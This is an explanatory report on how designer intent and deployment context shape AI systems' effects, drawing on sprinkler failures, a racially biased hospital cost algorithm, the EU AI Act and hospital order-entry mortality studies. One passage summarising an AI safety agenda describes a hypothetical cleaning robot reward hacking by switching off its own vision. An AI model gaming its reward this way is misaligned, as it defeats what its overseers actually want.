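# Designer Intent and Implementation Context in the Effects of AI Systems

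## The two claims and the terms they use

An AI system's effects on people depend on its design and on the setting where it is used. Design means what the makers wanted the system to do and how they built it. The setting includes the staff, equipment, targets and rules of the place using it. Engineers, regulators and accident researchers disagree about how much each contributes, and the answer affects where to focus safety work and whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong.

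The first claim is that an AI system's effects on people depend more on where and how it is used than on what its designers intended. The second is that a safety system can cause harm by being present as well as by being absent. Both ideas also apply outside AI, and a fire sprinkler can illustrate them.

### One sprinkler in two rooms

An ordinary fire sprinkler is a water-filled pipe under the ceiling, with heads that open when the air around them gets hot enough. It is a *safety system*, meaning a device, function, rule or human check that somebody adds to prevent or limit harm. It is also *safety automation*, meaning a safety system that detects danger, warns or acts without waiting for a person. A standing order to clear cardboard out of the room is a safety system but not safety automation. The *designer intent* is the purpose and manner of use that the makers had in mind. For the sprinkler,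 the intent is to put water on a fire early, so that people get out and the building stands.

In a warehouse it does roughly that. *Warehouse Structure Fires* (McGree, 2025) estimates that US fire departments attended 1,508 warehouse fires a year between 2018 and 2022, which caused an average of three civilian deaths, 19 injuries and $323 million in direct property damage each year. McGree, writing for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which publishes a widely used sprinkler standard, considers properly designed sprinklers essential in warehouses. Across US buildings of all kinds, according to the NFPA figures summarised in Bieber's *NFPA sprinkler statistics*, sprinklers operated in 92% of the fires large enough to set them off and were effective in 97% of the fires in which they operated.

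Surprisingly, the same figures show no less property damage in warehouses with sprinklers than in those without. Bieber, of the German fire-protection body VdS, attributes this to selection. Owners install sprinklers where they expect large losses, so the figures compare risky buildings with sprinklers to safer ones without. That seems plausible, but it means the case for sprinklers in warehouses rests more on how reliably they control fires than on any measured reduction in damage.

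If the same pipe hangs over racks of servers, the device and its purpose are unchanged, but the *implementation context* is different. This term means the users, tasks, workflow, other equipment, incentives and rules amid which people put a system to work. Uptime Institute's *Fight Data Center Fires Using Good Old H2O* (2018) warns that water-based systems will destroy sensitive computing equipment when they activate. In a 2017 Uptime Institute survey, only 11% of respondents had ever had a fire anywhere in a data centre. Accidental discharges were three times as common as fires, though that count includes gas systems as well as water.

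Whether a sprinkler does more good than harm can depend on the room it is in. Suppose a room has *f* fires and *a* accidental discharges a year, the sprinkler saves an amount *S* per fire (after subtracting the damage its own water does), and an accidental soaking costs *W*. The yearly balance is *fS* − *aW*, which is positive only if *S*/*W* is greater than *a*/*f*. If there are three accidental discharges for every fire, the sprinkler has to save more than three times the cost of a soaking per fire. That is easy over pallets of tinned food, where *W* is small and *S* may be the value of the whole building. It is harder over servers, because *W* can be most of what the room is worth and fires that start in data halls are generally not serious. This calculation leaves out lives saved, which would count heavily in the sprinkler's favor.

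It also leaves open whose losses count. Uptime Institute notes that insurers and local authorities will generally accept the loss of the equipment as long as the system saves lives and preserves the building. An operator with millions invested in the equipment may not. The context can also change around an unchanged device. Bieber describes a hotel storeroom that once held chairs and later holds foam mattresses, so the sprinklers no longer suit the kind of fire that could start there.

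### Hazards, and a Friday in 2011

A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm under unfavourable conditions. For example, a full water pipe above a running server is a hazard even when it isn't leaking. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, uses a stricter definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which a hazard is a state that will lead to a loss when it coincides with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, also distinguish hazards from losses. Because a hazard exists before anything has gone wrong, engineers can find it and remove it.

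NASA's *Triggering an Office Fire Alarm Shut Down an Adjacent Data Center* (2012) records a less obvious one, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. On 26 August 2011 a sprinkler head in an office leaked and then failed. The water soaked several cubicles and did little damage. But the office shared a fire alarm with the data centre next door, and the alarm cut power to the centre, which was supporting the assembly and testing of a Mars mission. Staff believed they had ten minutes to override the shutdown, but the cut-off was immediate. A delay would not have complied with the fire code.

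One sprinkler head broke, but no water fell on the computers. The alarm and the power cut then worked as wired. Kroll and colleagues go further, arguing that many accidents happen without any broken part.

To fix the problem, the laboratory gave the data centre its own sprinkler system, separate from the office's, with pipes that stay dry until a valve opens electrically. Water flows only if a sprinkler head and a separate detector both trigger. Despite its warning about water, Uptime Institute recommends similar systems for most data centres. Designers who plan for the computer room can therefore do a good deal to reduce the risk of water damage.

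However, Bieber reports that dry-pipe systems failed to operate in 14% of fires, compared with 7% for systems whose pipes always hold water. Gas, the other common substitute, can also cause problems. The noise of a high-pressure release can shake hard drives out of alignment, and in 2017 an accidental discharge during testing put a bank's data centre in Eastern Europe out of action for several days. Specialists disagree about which system is best. ISACA's *Fire Protection of Computer Rooms* describes the ideal as gas combined with sprinklers whose pipes stay dry until triggered. Uptime Institute thinks that having two systems is usually unnecessary and may even add risk.

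### Where an AI system stops

AI has no visible boundary between the device and its surroundings, as a sprinkler does, and the terms used to describe it are poorly defined. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model". Many of these definitions were vague about the boundary between the two.

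Sun and colleagues propose workable definitions of their own. An *AI model* is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, considered apart from its use. In today's neural networks, it consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that arranges them. An *AI system* is one or more models together with the software, tools and interface through which people use them. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an operator stores alongside a language model. It strongly affects the model's output, but Sun and colleagues count it as part of the system because it contains no trained parameters. They do the same with a database from which the model draws documents.

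This distinction has legal consequences. A Chinese court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model, reasoning that components of the system had drawn out the behaviour.

A *deployed system* is an AI system together with its users, procedures, incentives and surroundings. For example, when a bank scores loan applicants, the model is the trained scorer, and the AI system adds the screen that displays the score. The deployed system also includes the staff who approve or refuse the loan, the targets their managers set, and any process applicants have for complaining.

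Kroll and colleagues use "AI system" for this whole, including institutional incentives and cultural beliefs, because they want analysts to look at all of it. But this usage would make the first claim, that an AI system's effects depend on its surroundings, true by definition, since the surroundings would already be part of the system. No evidence could then count for or against the claim. With the narrower sense, we can investigate what happens when the same AI system moves from one deployed system to another, as the sprinkler moved from the warehouse to the computer room.

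### How the claims connect

A safety system is a technology. If the effects of technologies depend on their setting, then a safety system that protects people in one place may hurt them in another. In this report, "failure by presence" means harm that would not have occurred without the safety system.

The inference is sound but limited, because an effect can vary enormously between settings without becoming harmful. A sprinkler may save the guests in a hotel and achieve nothing in an empty shed, and do no damage in either. The Local Government Association, which represents councils in England, puts the chance of a sprinkler discharging accidentally because of a manufacturing defect at 1 in 14 million per year of service. The first claim can therefore be true even if the second describes something that hardly ever happens.

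That number covers only manufacturing defects in the device. The survey in which accidental discharges outnumber fires covers everything that can set off a suppression system in service, and the causes that Uptime Institute mentions include human error, dust and botched testing. A system can therefore go off by accident fairly often even when its sprinkler heads are almost free of defects.

The second claim also does not depend on the first. A sprinkler with a badly made seal would leak in any building, whatever the building contained. The harm would come from the presence of a safety system, and its cause would lie entirely in the device.

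### Weak and strong readings

People make each claim in a weak or a strong form. In the weak form, the first claim is that context matters, and the second is that safety systems sometimes do harm. In the strong form, the first is that intent hardly matters, and the second is that safety systems often do harm. People who argue for these claims tend to establish the weak form and then reason as if they had established the strong one.

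The weak readings need little evidence. For sprinklers, a comparison of two rooms is enough to support the first, and what went wrong on one Friday is enough to support the second. Testing whether intent hardly matters requires keeping the setting fixed and deliberately changing the design. If the results then change as the designers wanted, intent matters. The laboratory's new sprinkler suggests that it does, because an alarm in the office can no longer cut the data centre's power.

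Testing whether safety systems *often* do harm requires counting both their rescues and their mishaps. *Fire suppression system causes State of New Jersey data center outage*, a report by the trade publication DCD, describes a discharge that took government agencies offline for more than 24 hours and calls such equipment a regular cause of downtime. That may well be right, but "regular" does not specify a rate, and the fires that the same equipment puts out do not make the news. As evidence of benefit, Bieber gives 0.9 deaths per 1,000 fires in US homes with sprinklers and 8.3 in homes without. The gap is very large, though other differences between the homes may account for some of it.

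The first claim, worded with "more than", falls between its two readings. Whether context or design explains more depends on which contexts and designs one compares. Context will account for nearly all the variation if one model of sprinkler is installed in very different rooms, but design will if five types are installed in the same computer room. Someone who reports that context dominates should therefore state the range of contexts and designs compared.

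The claim that effects depend on how people use a technology also has a political side, because it can be a serious finding about accidents or an excuse. Kroll and colleagues recall that the American car industry once blamed crashes on reckless drivers, and that Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) attacked this explanation as a way of excusing carmakers. Evidence from aviation, medicine, driving, nuclear power, power grids and AI bears on both readings of both claims. It helps to check each case against both readings, because a case that settles the weak one may leave the strong one unresolved.

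### The stake in severe AI risk

Much of the effort to prevent serious harm from AI goes into making models behave as their developers intend and adding safeguards around them. Kroll and colleagues list the main approaches: alignment (steering a model towards desired behaviour), benchmarks and red-teaming (probing for known ways of failing), training against hostile inputs, filters and guardrails that check for unsafe behaviour, and monitoring after release. They think many of these confuse safety with better functioning. Dobbe holds that technical choices about the model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, though this is disputed. Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of existential risk "from AI" as a distraction from real systems, but their list is a fairly accurate description of what people worried about catastrophe rely on.

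If the strong readings were true, much of that reliance would be misplaced. Getting the intention right would give little protection, and adding another layer of safeguards might add another source of failure. If only the weak readings hold, the work is worth doing, but we still need to find out how each safeguard behaves where people install it. Sprinkler engineers can learn this from experience, since US fire services attend about 53,000 fires a year in buildings with sprinklers. There will not be that many AI catastrophes to learn from, so most of the learning has to come from smaller accidents and from other industries.

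## What a designer's intention settles and what it leaves open

A designer starts with a purpose, such as keeping draughts out of a lobby. Someone turns that into a written specification, perhaps for a revolving door that never leaves an open path to the street. A manufacturer builds the door, people use it, and its use has consequences, including some for people who never use it. *Materializing Morality* (Verbeek, 2006), a philosophical essay on the ethics of engineering design, mentions revolving doors as a case where the problem appeared only in the consequences. The doors kept draughts out and visitors used them as intended, but people in wheelchairs could not get into the building.

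Problems can also start earlier. A purpose can be harmful from the start, or combine two aims that later conflict. A specification can replace the purpose with something easier to measure. The built system can depart from its specification because of a programming error or, in a trained AI model, because the training examples differ from the cases it later receives. Users can misunderstand the system or use it for something else. For example, the laboratory staff misunderstood an alarm that worked exactly as wired, and believed they had ten minutes to override a power cut.

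Small departures from a designer's purpose can add up. If each of the four transitions (purpose to specification, specification to behaviour, behaviour to use, use to consequences) preserved the purpose nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would preserve it only about two-thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). This calculation is only illustrative, because real transitions are not independent and designers who watch their product in use can revise it.

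### A cost label in place of a health label

A well-measured mismatch between a system's purpose and its specification comes from American hospitals. Many of them run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex health needs, and they use commercial software to choose candidates. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm. The study used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, their medical records, and information about what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the label, meaning the quantity the algorithm learned to predict, was each patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

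Cost was a reasonable thing to predict because sicker patients generally receive more care, insurance claims record spending precisely, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. The algorithm also predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year. To explain this gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers that come with poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

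The rest follows almost by arithmetic. Write *R* for the risk score, *C* for cost and *H* for illness. The algorithm came close to satisfying

E[*C* | *R*, Black] = E[*C* | *R*, White],

which means that patients with the same score cost the same on average, whatever their race. If Black patients cost less at any given level of illness, however, a Black patient who costs as much as a White patient will on average be sicker. Hence

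E[*H* | *R*, Black] > E[*H* | *R*, White].

The developers had left race out of the inputs, but this gap remained, and predicting cost more accurately would not close it. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the Black share of patients above the score from 17.7% to 46.5%.

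Ordinary quality checks would probably have missed the problem. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026), cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable, well-measured quantity, and the model would have passed too.

The software referred many patients to doctors for a decision, which gave the doctors a chance to repair the damage, but they repaired very little of it. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health among them had been chosen.

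Changing the design reduced the disparity much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. These numbers come from stored records, so they measure who would have received a high score, not whether anyone's health improved.

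In *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism*, a commentary on the study, Benjamin (2019) contrasts this with an earlier era when the intention to deepen racial inequality was more explicit. Here a "seemingly benign choice of label" was enough to deepen it. That seems right, though the intention is harder to identify than it looks. If a hospital bought the software to find the sickest patients, the specification did not match the purpose. If it mainly wanted to reduce spending, the specification matched fairly well and the fault lay in the purpose. Probably both aims were present, and nobody had to choose between them until the results came in.

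### The designer fallacy

Ihde (2008), in *The Designer Fallacy and Technological Imagination*, gives a name to the assumption that a designer's aims explain what a technology turns into. The name comes from literary criticism, where the "intentional fallacy" is the mistake of taking a text's meaning to lie in what its author intended. Ihde, an American philosopher of technology, argues roughly as follows:

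1. On the usual picture, a designer has an idea and imposes it on pliable material, and people then use the result as the designer had in mind.
2. Materials are not that pliable. They have constraints and potentials that the designer did not put there.
3. People use technologies in ways that nobody intended, with consequences that nobody intended.
4. Which use takes hold depends on the surrounding culture, and a single technology can settle into several stable uses. Ihde calls this *multistability*.

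It follows that the designer's intention cannot by itself account for a technology's use or effects.

Verbeek repeats two of Ihde's cases, the typewriter and the telephone. On Ihde's account, inventors developed them as aids for blind people and people with poor hearing, and the wider public came to use them for general writing and communication. The typewriter supports the argument up to a point, but it still puts letters on paper, so its users changed more than its function did. The telephone is a weaker example. Alexander Graham Bell did teach deaf pupils, but he titled his 1876 patent "Improvement in Telegraphy", which suggests that he had communication over a distance in mind early on.

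Ihde's premises describe how outcomes diverge from designers' intentions but explain little of why. The sociologist Robert K. Merton had listed reasons much earlier, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). People may not know enough to foresee the result. They may err, for instance by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want the immediate result so badly that they ignore further consequences, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". They may feel bound by their basic values to act whatever the outcome. And a public prediction may change the behaviour it predicts and so fail to come true.

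The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Trials and monitoring in use can address ignorance, but immediate interest calls for a check by somebody who does not share it. Error, or the convenience of data that insurers already held, seems to explain the health-cost algorithm better than ignorance does. Obermeyer and colleagues note that researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care for the same need. A developer who had asked a health economist could have learned of the problem before writing any code.

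### What designers can build in

Designers can reasonably reply to Ihde that some of what they build in works regardless of the user's reasons. A speed bump slows drivers whether they are late for work or lost, because it can damage their shock absorbers. A road sign, by contrast, works only on people who read and respect it. Verbeek takes the speed bump example from the sociologists Madeleine Akrich and Bruno Latour, who use the word *script* for the way an object prescribes what its users do. Another of their examples is a car that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt.

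Designers could also point out that people usually use most things roughly as their makers intended. In US fires large enough to set off sprinklers, for example, the sprinklers nearly always operated and nearly always helped. Such ordinary successes are rarely written about. A few surprising cases are enough for Ihde to show that intention alone does not determine how a technology is used. To show that intention is a poor guide to use, he would need a sample of technologies that were not chosen for their surprising uses, and a series of historical examples is not such a sample.

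The political theorist Langdon Winner raises a different objection in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He discusses the maxim that technology itself does not matter, only the social or economic system around it. He finds "an obvious wisdom" in it, as a cure for the belief that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society, but he thinks that people who take it literally stop looking at the technical objects, and that these objects can settle political questions.

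Winner's best-known example is about two hundred low bridges over the roads of Long Island. He says the New York planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep out buses, and therefore the poor and Black passengers who depended on them. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, Joerges concludes that the story is false. If so, Winner loses an example of deliberate harm, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He also describes a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California perfected from the late 1940s. It replaced picking by hand and reduced costs, and it favoured large farms over small ones. Winner attributes that advantage to the machine's size and price, and sees no plot behind it.

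Verbeek's position lies between Ihde's and Winner's. He holds that a technology's influence on conduct comes from the designer, who builds in prescriptions, from the users, who interpret them, and from the technology itself, which can have effects that neither foresaw. Verbeek wants designers to consider this influence, since a design will affect people even if its designer doesn't think about how. Designers can imagine the product in use, or discuss it with users, pressure groups and companies during the design process. He accepts that they will miss some effects with either method.

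The claim that intent does not determine effects is easily confused with the claim that design does not influence them. Suppose that *E* = *f*(*d*, *c*), where *E* is the effect on people, *d* the design as built and *c* the implementation context. Intent affects *E* mainly through *d*, and only loosely, because people with the same aim can build different things. A single case in which the intent stayed the same and *E* changed is enough to show that intent does not determine effects, but showing that design does not influence them would require showing that *E* stays the same for every *d*.

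Ihde is right that a designer's intent does not determine a technology's effects, and the health-cost algorithm supports his argument. But people who cite such cases to show that design hardly matters draw the wrong conclusion. The algorithm is strong evidence that design matters, because the measured bias fell by 84% when the developers changed the label and kept the patients, records and stated goal the same. Similarly, an architect can let wheelchair users in by putting an ordinary door beside a revolving one.

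The disparity in this case also depended on context. If Black and White patients with the same illnesses had received the same care, the cost label would have done little or no harm of this kind. Because removing either the label or the unequal access would have removed most of the disparity, we can't meaningfully say what percentage of the harm came from the design and what percentage from society, much as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

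### Accidents as departures from intent

AI safety researchers have often judged systems by what their designers wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential research agenda, describes an accident as a case in which a designer had some objective or task in mind and the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". It then sorts accidents by where the process went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example.

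Sometimes the designer writes down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path (a negative side effect), and one rewarded for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision (reward hacking). Sometimes the designer knows the right objective, but it is impractical to check often whether the robot is meeting it. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object. Even with the right objective, the robot may cause harm while it learns or when it works somewhere new. It may try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket, or clean a factory floor using methods it learned in an office that are dangerous in a factory.

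Most of these failures occur between purpose and specification or between specification and behaviour, and the scheme handles them well. The cost label is a clear case of a wrong objective, a category the scheme included three years before Obermeyer and colleagues published. Amodei and colleagues also consider surroundings, suggesting that a designer might want to keep the robot from ever carrying water near delicate electronic equipment, whether or not it plans to clean there. This is the same problem as the sprinkler over the servers, and here the designer is expected to anticipate it.

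In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compare three of the agenda's categories with real incidents. They object to defining accidents by the designer's intention, partly because this presumes a benevolent designer. If an accident is a departure from what the designer wanted, then harm that the designer foresaw and accepted is not an accident. Merton wrote of "unanticipated" consequences, which differ from unintended ones because a company can foresee a side effect, regret it and still go ahead. Raji and Dobbe cite the lawsuit against Netflix over the Netflix Prize, which set the privacy of subscribers' viewing records against better recommendations. US law protects video records unusually strongly, and they doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without that protection. They also count harms that occur before anyone uses the system,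 such as the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition.

They also complain that the agenda neglects implementation, which includes building, integrating, maintaining and supervising a system in a real organisation. They interpret two fatal crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla, as failures of supervision more than of software. They also describe a tool based on IBM's Watson that was meant to advise cancer doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented the developers from using patient records, so they relied on official guidelines and journal articles. When regulators approved a promising new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed but Watson's recommendations did not. When the project ended, no doctor had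 trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

The 2016 agenda did not claim to cover everything. Amodei and colleagues list privacy, security, fairness and economic effects as separate problems that deserve work. A technical field also needs some standard of correct behaviour, and the designer's objective is the obvious one to start from. These points are a reasonable defence of the definition, but not of how people came to use it. Amodei and colleagues remark that public discussion often calls the reduction of accident risk "AI safety", so the name of the whole subject went to one part of it. Someone who then asks whether a system is "safe" may learn only whether it does what its maker wanted.

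Raji and Dobbe are right that the agenda has a gap on implementation, although their cases are weaker evidence than they suggest. The agenda treats a change of setting mainly as a change in the model's inputs, and barely covers managers who don't check on their staff or doctors who don't trust a screen. But Watson's reliance on guidelines instead of patients is an example of a poor proxy for the real goal, and Raji and Dobbe themselves discuss it under one of the agenda's headings. They also chose each incident to fit a category. A handful of cases chosen this way can reveal what the categories leave out, but cannot support their broader conclusion that reports on such failures hardly ever attribute them to a technological malfunction.

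### Intended purpose in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 relies on documents to establish a designer's intention, which cannot be observed directly. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop an AI system or have it developed and put it on the market under their own name, from *deployers*, who use it in their work. A system's *intended purpose* is the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A claim in a brochure therefore helps define the intended purpose, as does a statement limiting the system to adult patients.

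If providers had to consider only the intended purpose, they could declare a narrow one and disown everything else. The Act therefore adds *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which means use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and forbidding an obvious misuse in the manual does not remove that duty. The duty does not extend to unforeseeable uses, so it leaves out some of what Merton called ignorance.

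Responsibility can also move from a system's provider to its deployer. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they put their own brand on another company's system, modify it substantially or repurpose it for a high-risk use. For example, an employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under the Act, has to do the risk assessment and documentation required of a provider. The original provider generally has to cooperate and supply information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change.

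In effect, the legislators accepted Ihde's point that users can give a technology a new purpose, and assigned the duties to whoever does so. But the rule on repurposing would not have covered the health-cost algorithm, because the hospitals used it for the purpose its makers had stated. Under such a law, the provider would have to find the problem in its own risk assessment, or the deployer would have to find it through monitoring.

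These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

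One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act sets out general requirements, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into technical standards. A provider that follows those standards is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

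## The same kind of system in different settings

The AI Act's definition of intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use, so a provider needs to know which conditions make a difference. Several of these conditions can vary independently. The users may be specialists or members of the public, and most of their cases may be serious or trivial. Depending on the workflow, a warning may appear before a doctor has acted or too late to help. Staff may have been trained last week or months ago, and their managers may or may not care whether they use the system. Other equipment also matters, including the internet connection and window blinds.

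Medicine is a good place to look for the effects of these conditions, because many hospitals buy the same products and all of them record deaths.

### Three children's hospitals

With *computerised physician order entry*, doctors type their orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper. The computer can warn about a wrong dose, and nobody has to decipher handwriting. Many American hospitals bought such software after a 1999 Institute of Medicine report on medical errors, largely to prevent mistakes.

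The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital over in six days in October 2002. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) tested whether this had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals, who often need treatment as soon as they arrive. In the 13 months before the change, 39 of 1,394 such children (2.80%) died, compared with 36 of 548 (6.57%) in the five months after it. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died. After adjustment for other factors that affect mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high with the new system (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). The five months included the winter, but according to The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006), the increase remained when the researchers compared matched five-month periods.

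Seattle Children's Hospital introduced its system in 2003. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) counted deaths in the hospital's 20-bed intensive care unit during the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46% among all 2,533 patients, and from 9.6% to 6.29% among the 284 transferred from another hospital. Neither fall was statistically significant.

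Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford followed in November 2007. Christopher Longhurst, a physician there, led a hospital-wide study that compared 80,063 discharges before the change with 17,432 after it. Friedman (2010) reports for Stanford Medicine that mortality fell by 20% over 18 months, or about two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges and 36 fewer deaths in total. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.8% to 40%.

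| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | October 2002 | 2003 | November 2007 |
| Patients counted | Children transferred from other hospitals | All intensive care patients | All inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Months before and after | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 | 82 and 18 |
| Mortality | 2.80% to 6.57% | 4.22% to 3.46% (not significant) | Down 20% after adjustment |

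All three hospitals bought their software from the same vendor, Cerner, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), an interview with Longhurst. Seattle installed the same system as Pittsburgh. Stanford's version probably differed more, since it came five years later and Longhurst says the hospital customised it "a tremendous amount".

### What went wrong in Pittsburgh

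Delay is the main suspected cause. Before the change, doctors in Pittsburgh could write orders while a child was still on the way. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Carcillo, one of the study's main authors, describes other delays in *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). An order that took seconds by hand could need 10 to 20 clicks. If a child reacted badly to the first drug, the doctor could not add another order while the pharmacist was working on the first. Nurses, who used to prepare urgent drugs straight from a dispensing machine, now had to wait for the computer order to go through.

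The Hospitalist adds that the hospital had no working sets of ready-made orders, that a nurse had to activate each order before anyone could act on it, and that the computers sometimes froze. It also mentions an earlier study from the same hospital that found a significant improvement in adverse drug events after the switch. The system may therefore have prevented medication errors, as the hospital intended, while delaying treatment for the children who needed it most urgently.

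Opinions differ on how far to blame the software. *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes* (Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, 2006) lists five changes that Pittsburgh made together, only one of which was computerised ordering. For example, the hospital also moved the dispensing of medicines from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and doctors were further from nurses while entering orders. A review titled *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007) criticises the hospital for launching the system over six days and training clinicians three months beforehand. Longhurst says "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". But Carcillo thinks the product suited general wards, where patients can wait for their drugs, and doubts that the technology can work for children who need many drugs quickly.

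Seattle's experience counts against that last doubt. Before the launch, Seattle's leaders went over Pittsburgh's problems with the people who had experienced them. Del Beccaro and colleagues describe the resulting changes: standard order sets and other ways to speed up ordering, a way to get emergency drugs without the computer, and an emphasis on doctors and nurses talking face to face.

However, not all of these changes were to the context. Talking face to face is part of the context, but an order set is part of what the doctor sees on the screen. A hospital that configures the software it buys does some of the design, so Pittsburgh and Seattle differed in design as well as in setting. Longhurst's slogan is right if "the software" means the vendor's product, but overstated if it means the system doctors used.

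### What before-and-after studies can show

*Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* (Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, 2006) collects comments from seven experts on the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies and describes the two as "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable". One reason is that they counted different patients. The Seattle study included only transferred children in intensive care, whereas just 57% of Pittsburgh's transferred children needed it. Before the change, transferred children died more than three times as often in the Seattle study as in the Pittsburgh one.

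The study periods also differed. Longhurst says that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all came in the first three months, and a 13-month average could hide a brief rise like that. But Del Beccaro and colleagues checked the first five months separately and again found a nonsignificant downward trend.

Seattle's result also rests on few deaths. Its percentages for transferred children imply about 12 deaths among 125 before the change and 10 among 159 after it. Those counts give a rough odds ratio of 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.26 to 1.5. This range is hard to reconcile with an increase as large as Pittsburgh's, but it is compatible with either a 50% rise or a large fall in the odds of death.

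Even a large study of this kind has trouble establishing cause. Write *D*(1, *c*) for the death rate in setting *c* with the software, and *D*(0, *c*) for the rate the same patients would have had without it. The effect of the software in that setting is

*D*(1, *c*) − *D*(0, *c*).

Nobody can observe the same patients both with and without the software, so a before-and-after study uses earlier patients to estimate the rate without it. The effects of anything else that changed in the meantime can then be mistaken for effects of the software. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish cause and effect.

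The same problem could make Stanford's result look too good. While introducing the software, the hospital also changed staffing in intensive care, set up rapid response teams and started a residency programme for nurses. The researchers compared Stanford with 42 similar hospitals to allow for national trends. ASCO Connection's *First study actually showing a decrease in mortality with hospital implementation* gives the ratio of observed to expected deaths as 0.45 at Stanford and 0.72 in the comparison group. The comparison makes a national trend an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the software's effect from that of the new response teams.

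The evidence about the mechanism is more persuasive than any of the three death rates. At Stanford, harm from medication was already rare and did not change significantly, but urgent drugs reached patients 20% faster. In Pittsburgh, doctors reported that treatment had slowed down. A change in the speed of treatment would explain both results, and delay would be most dangerous for the kind of patient that Han and colleagues studied.

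Attributing the difference to context also requires comparing the effect in one setting with the effect in another. A clean test would randomly assign many hospitals to four groups, with or without the software and with a hasty or a careful reorganisation of the work. None of the three studies comes close to this. Ammenwerth and colleagues conclude that success often depends more on the organisation than on the specific technology. That may be right, but three hospitals with one vendor can't show how much difference another product would have made, and keeping the product nearly constant makes context look dominant. Pooled studies of many hospitals are a better guide to whether such systems help on average.

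### When most cases are harmless

A system can perform differently in two settings with the same staff, training and equipment because it receives different cases. The *sensitivity* of a detector is the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other cases it does not flag. Suppose both are 90% and the detector checks 1,000 patients.

If 10% of the patients are ill, it flags 90 of the 100 who are ill and, wrongly, 90 of the 900 who are not. Half of its alerts are right. If only 1% are ill, it flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the other 990, so just 9 of its 108 alerts, or about 8%, are right. In general, for a share *p* of true cases,

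share of alerts that are right = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)).

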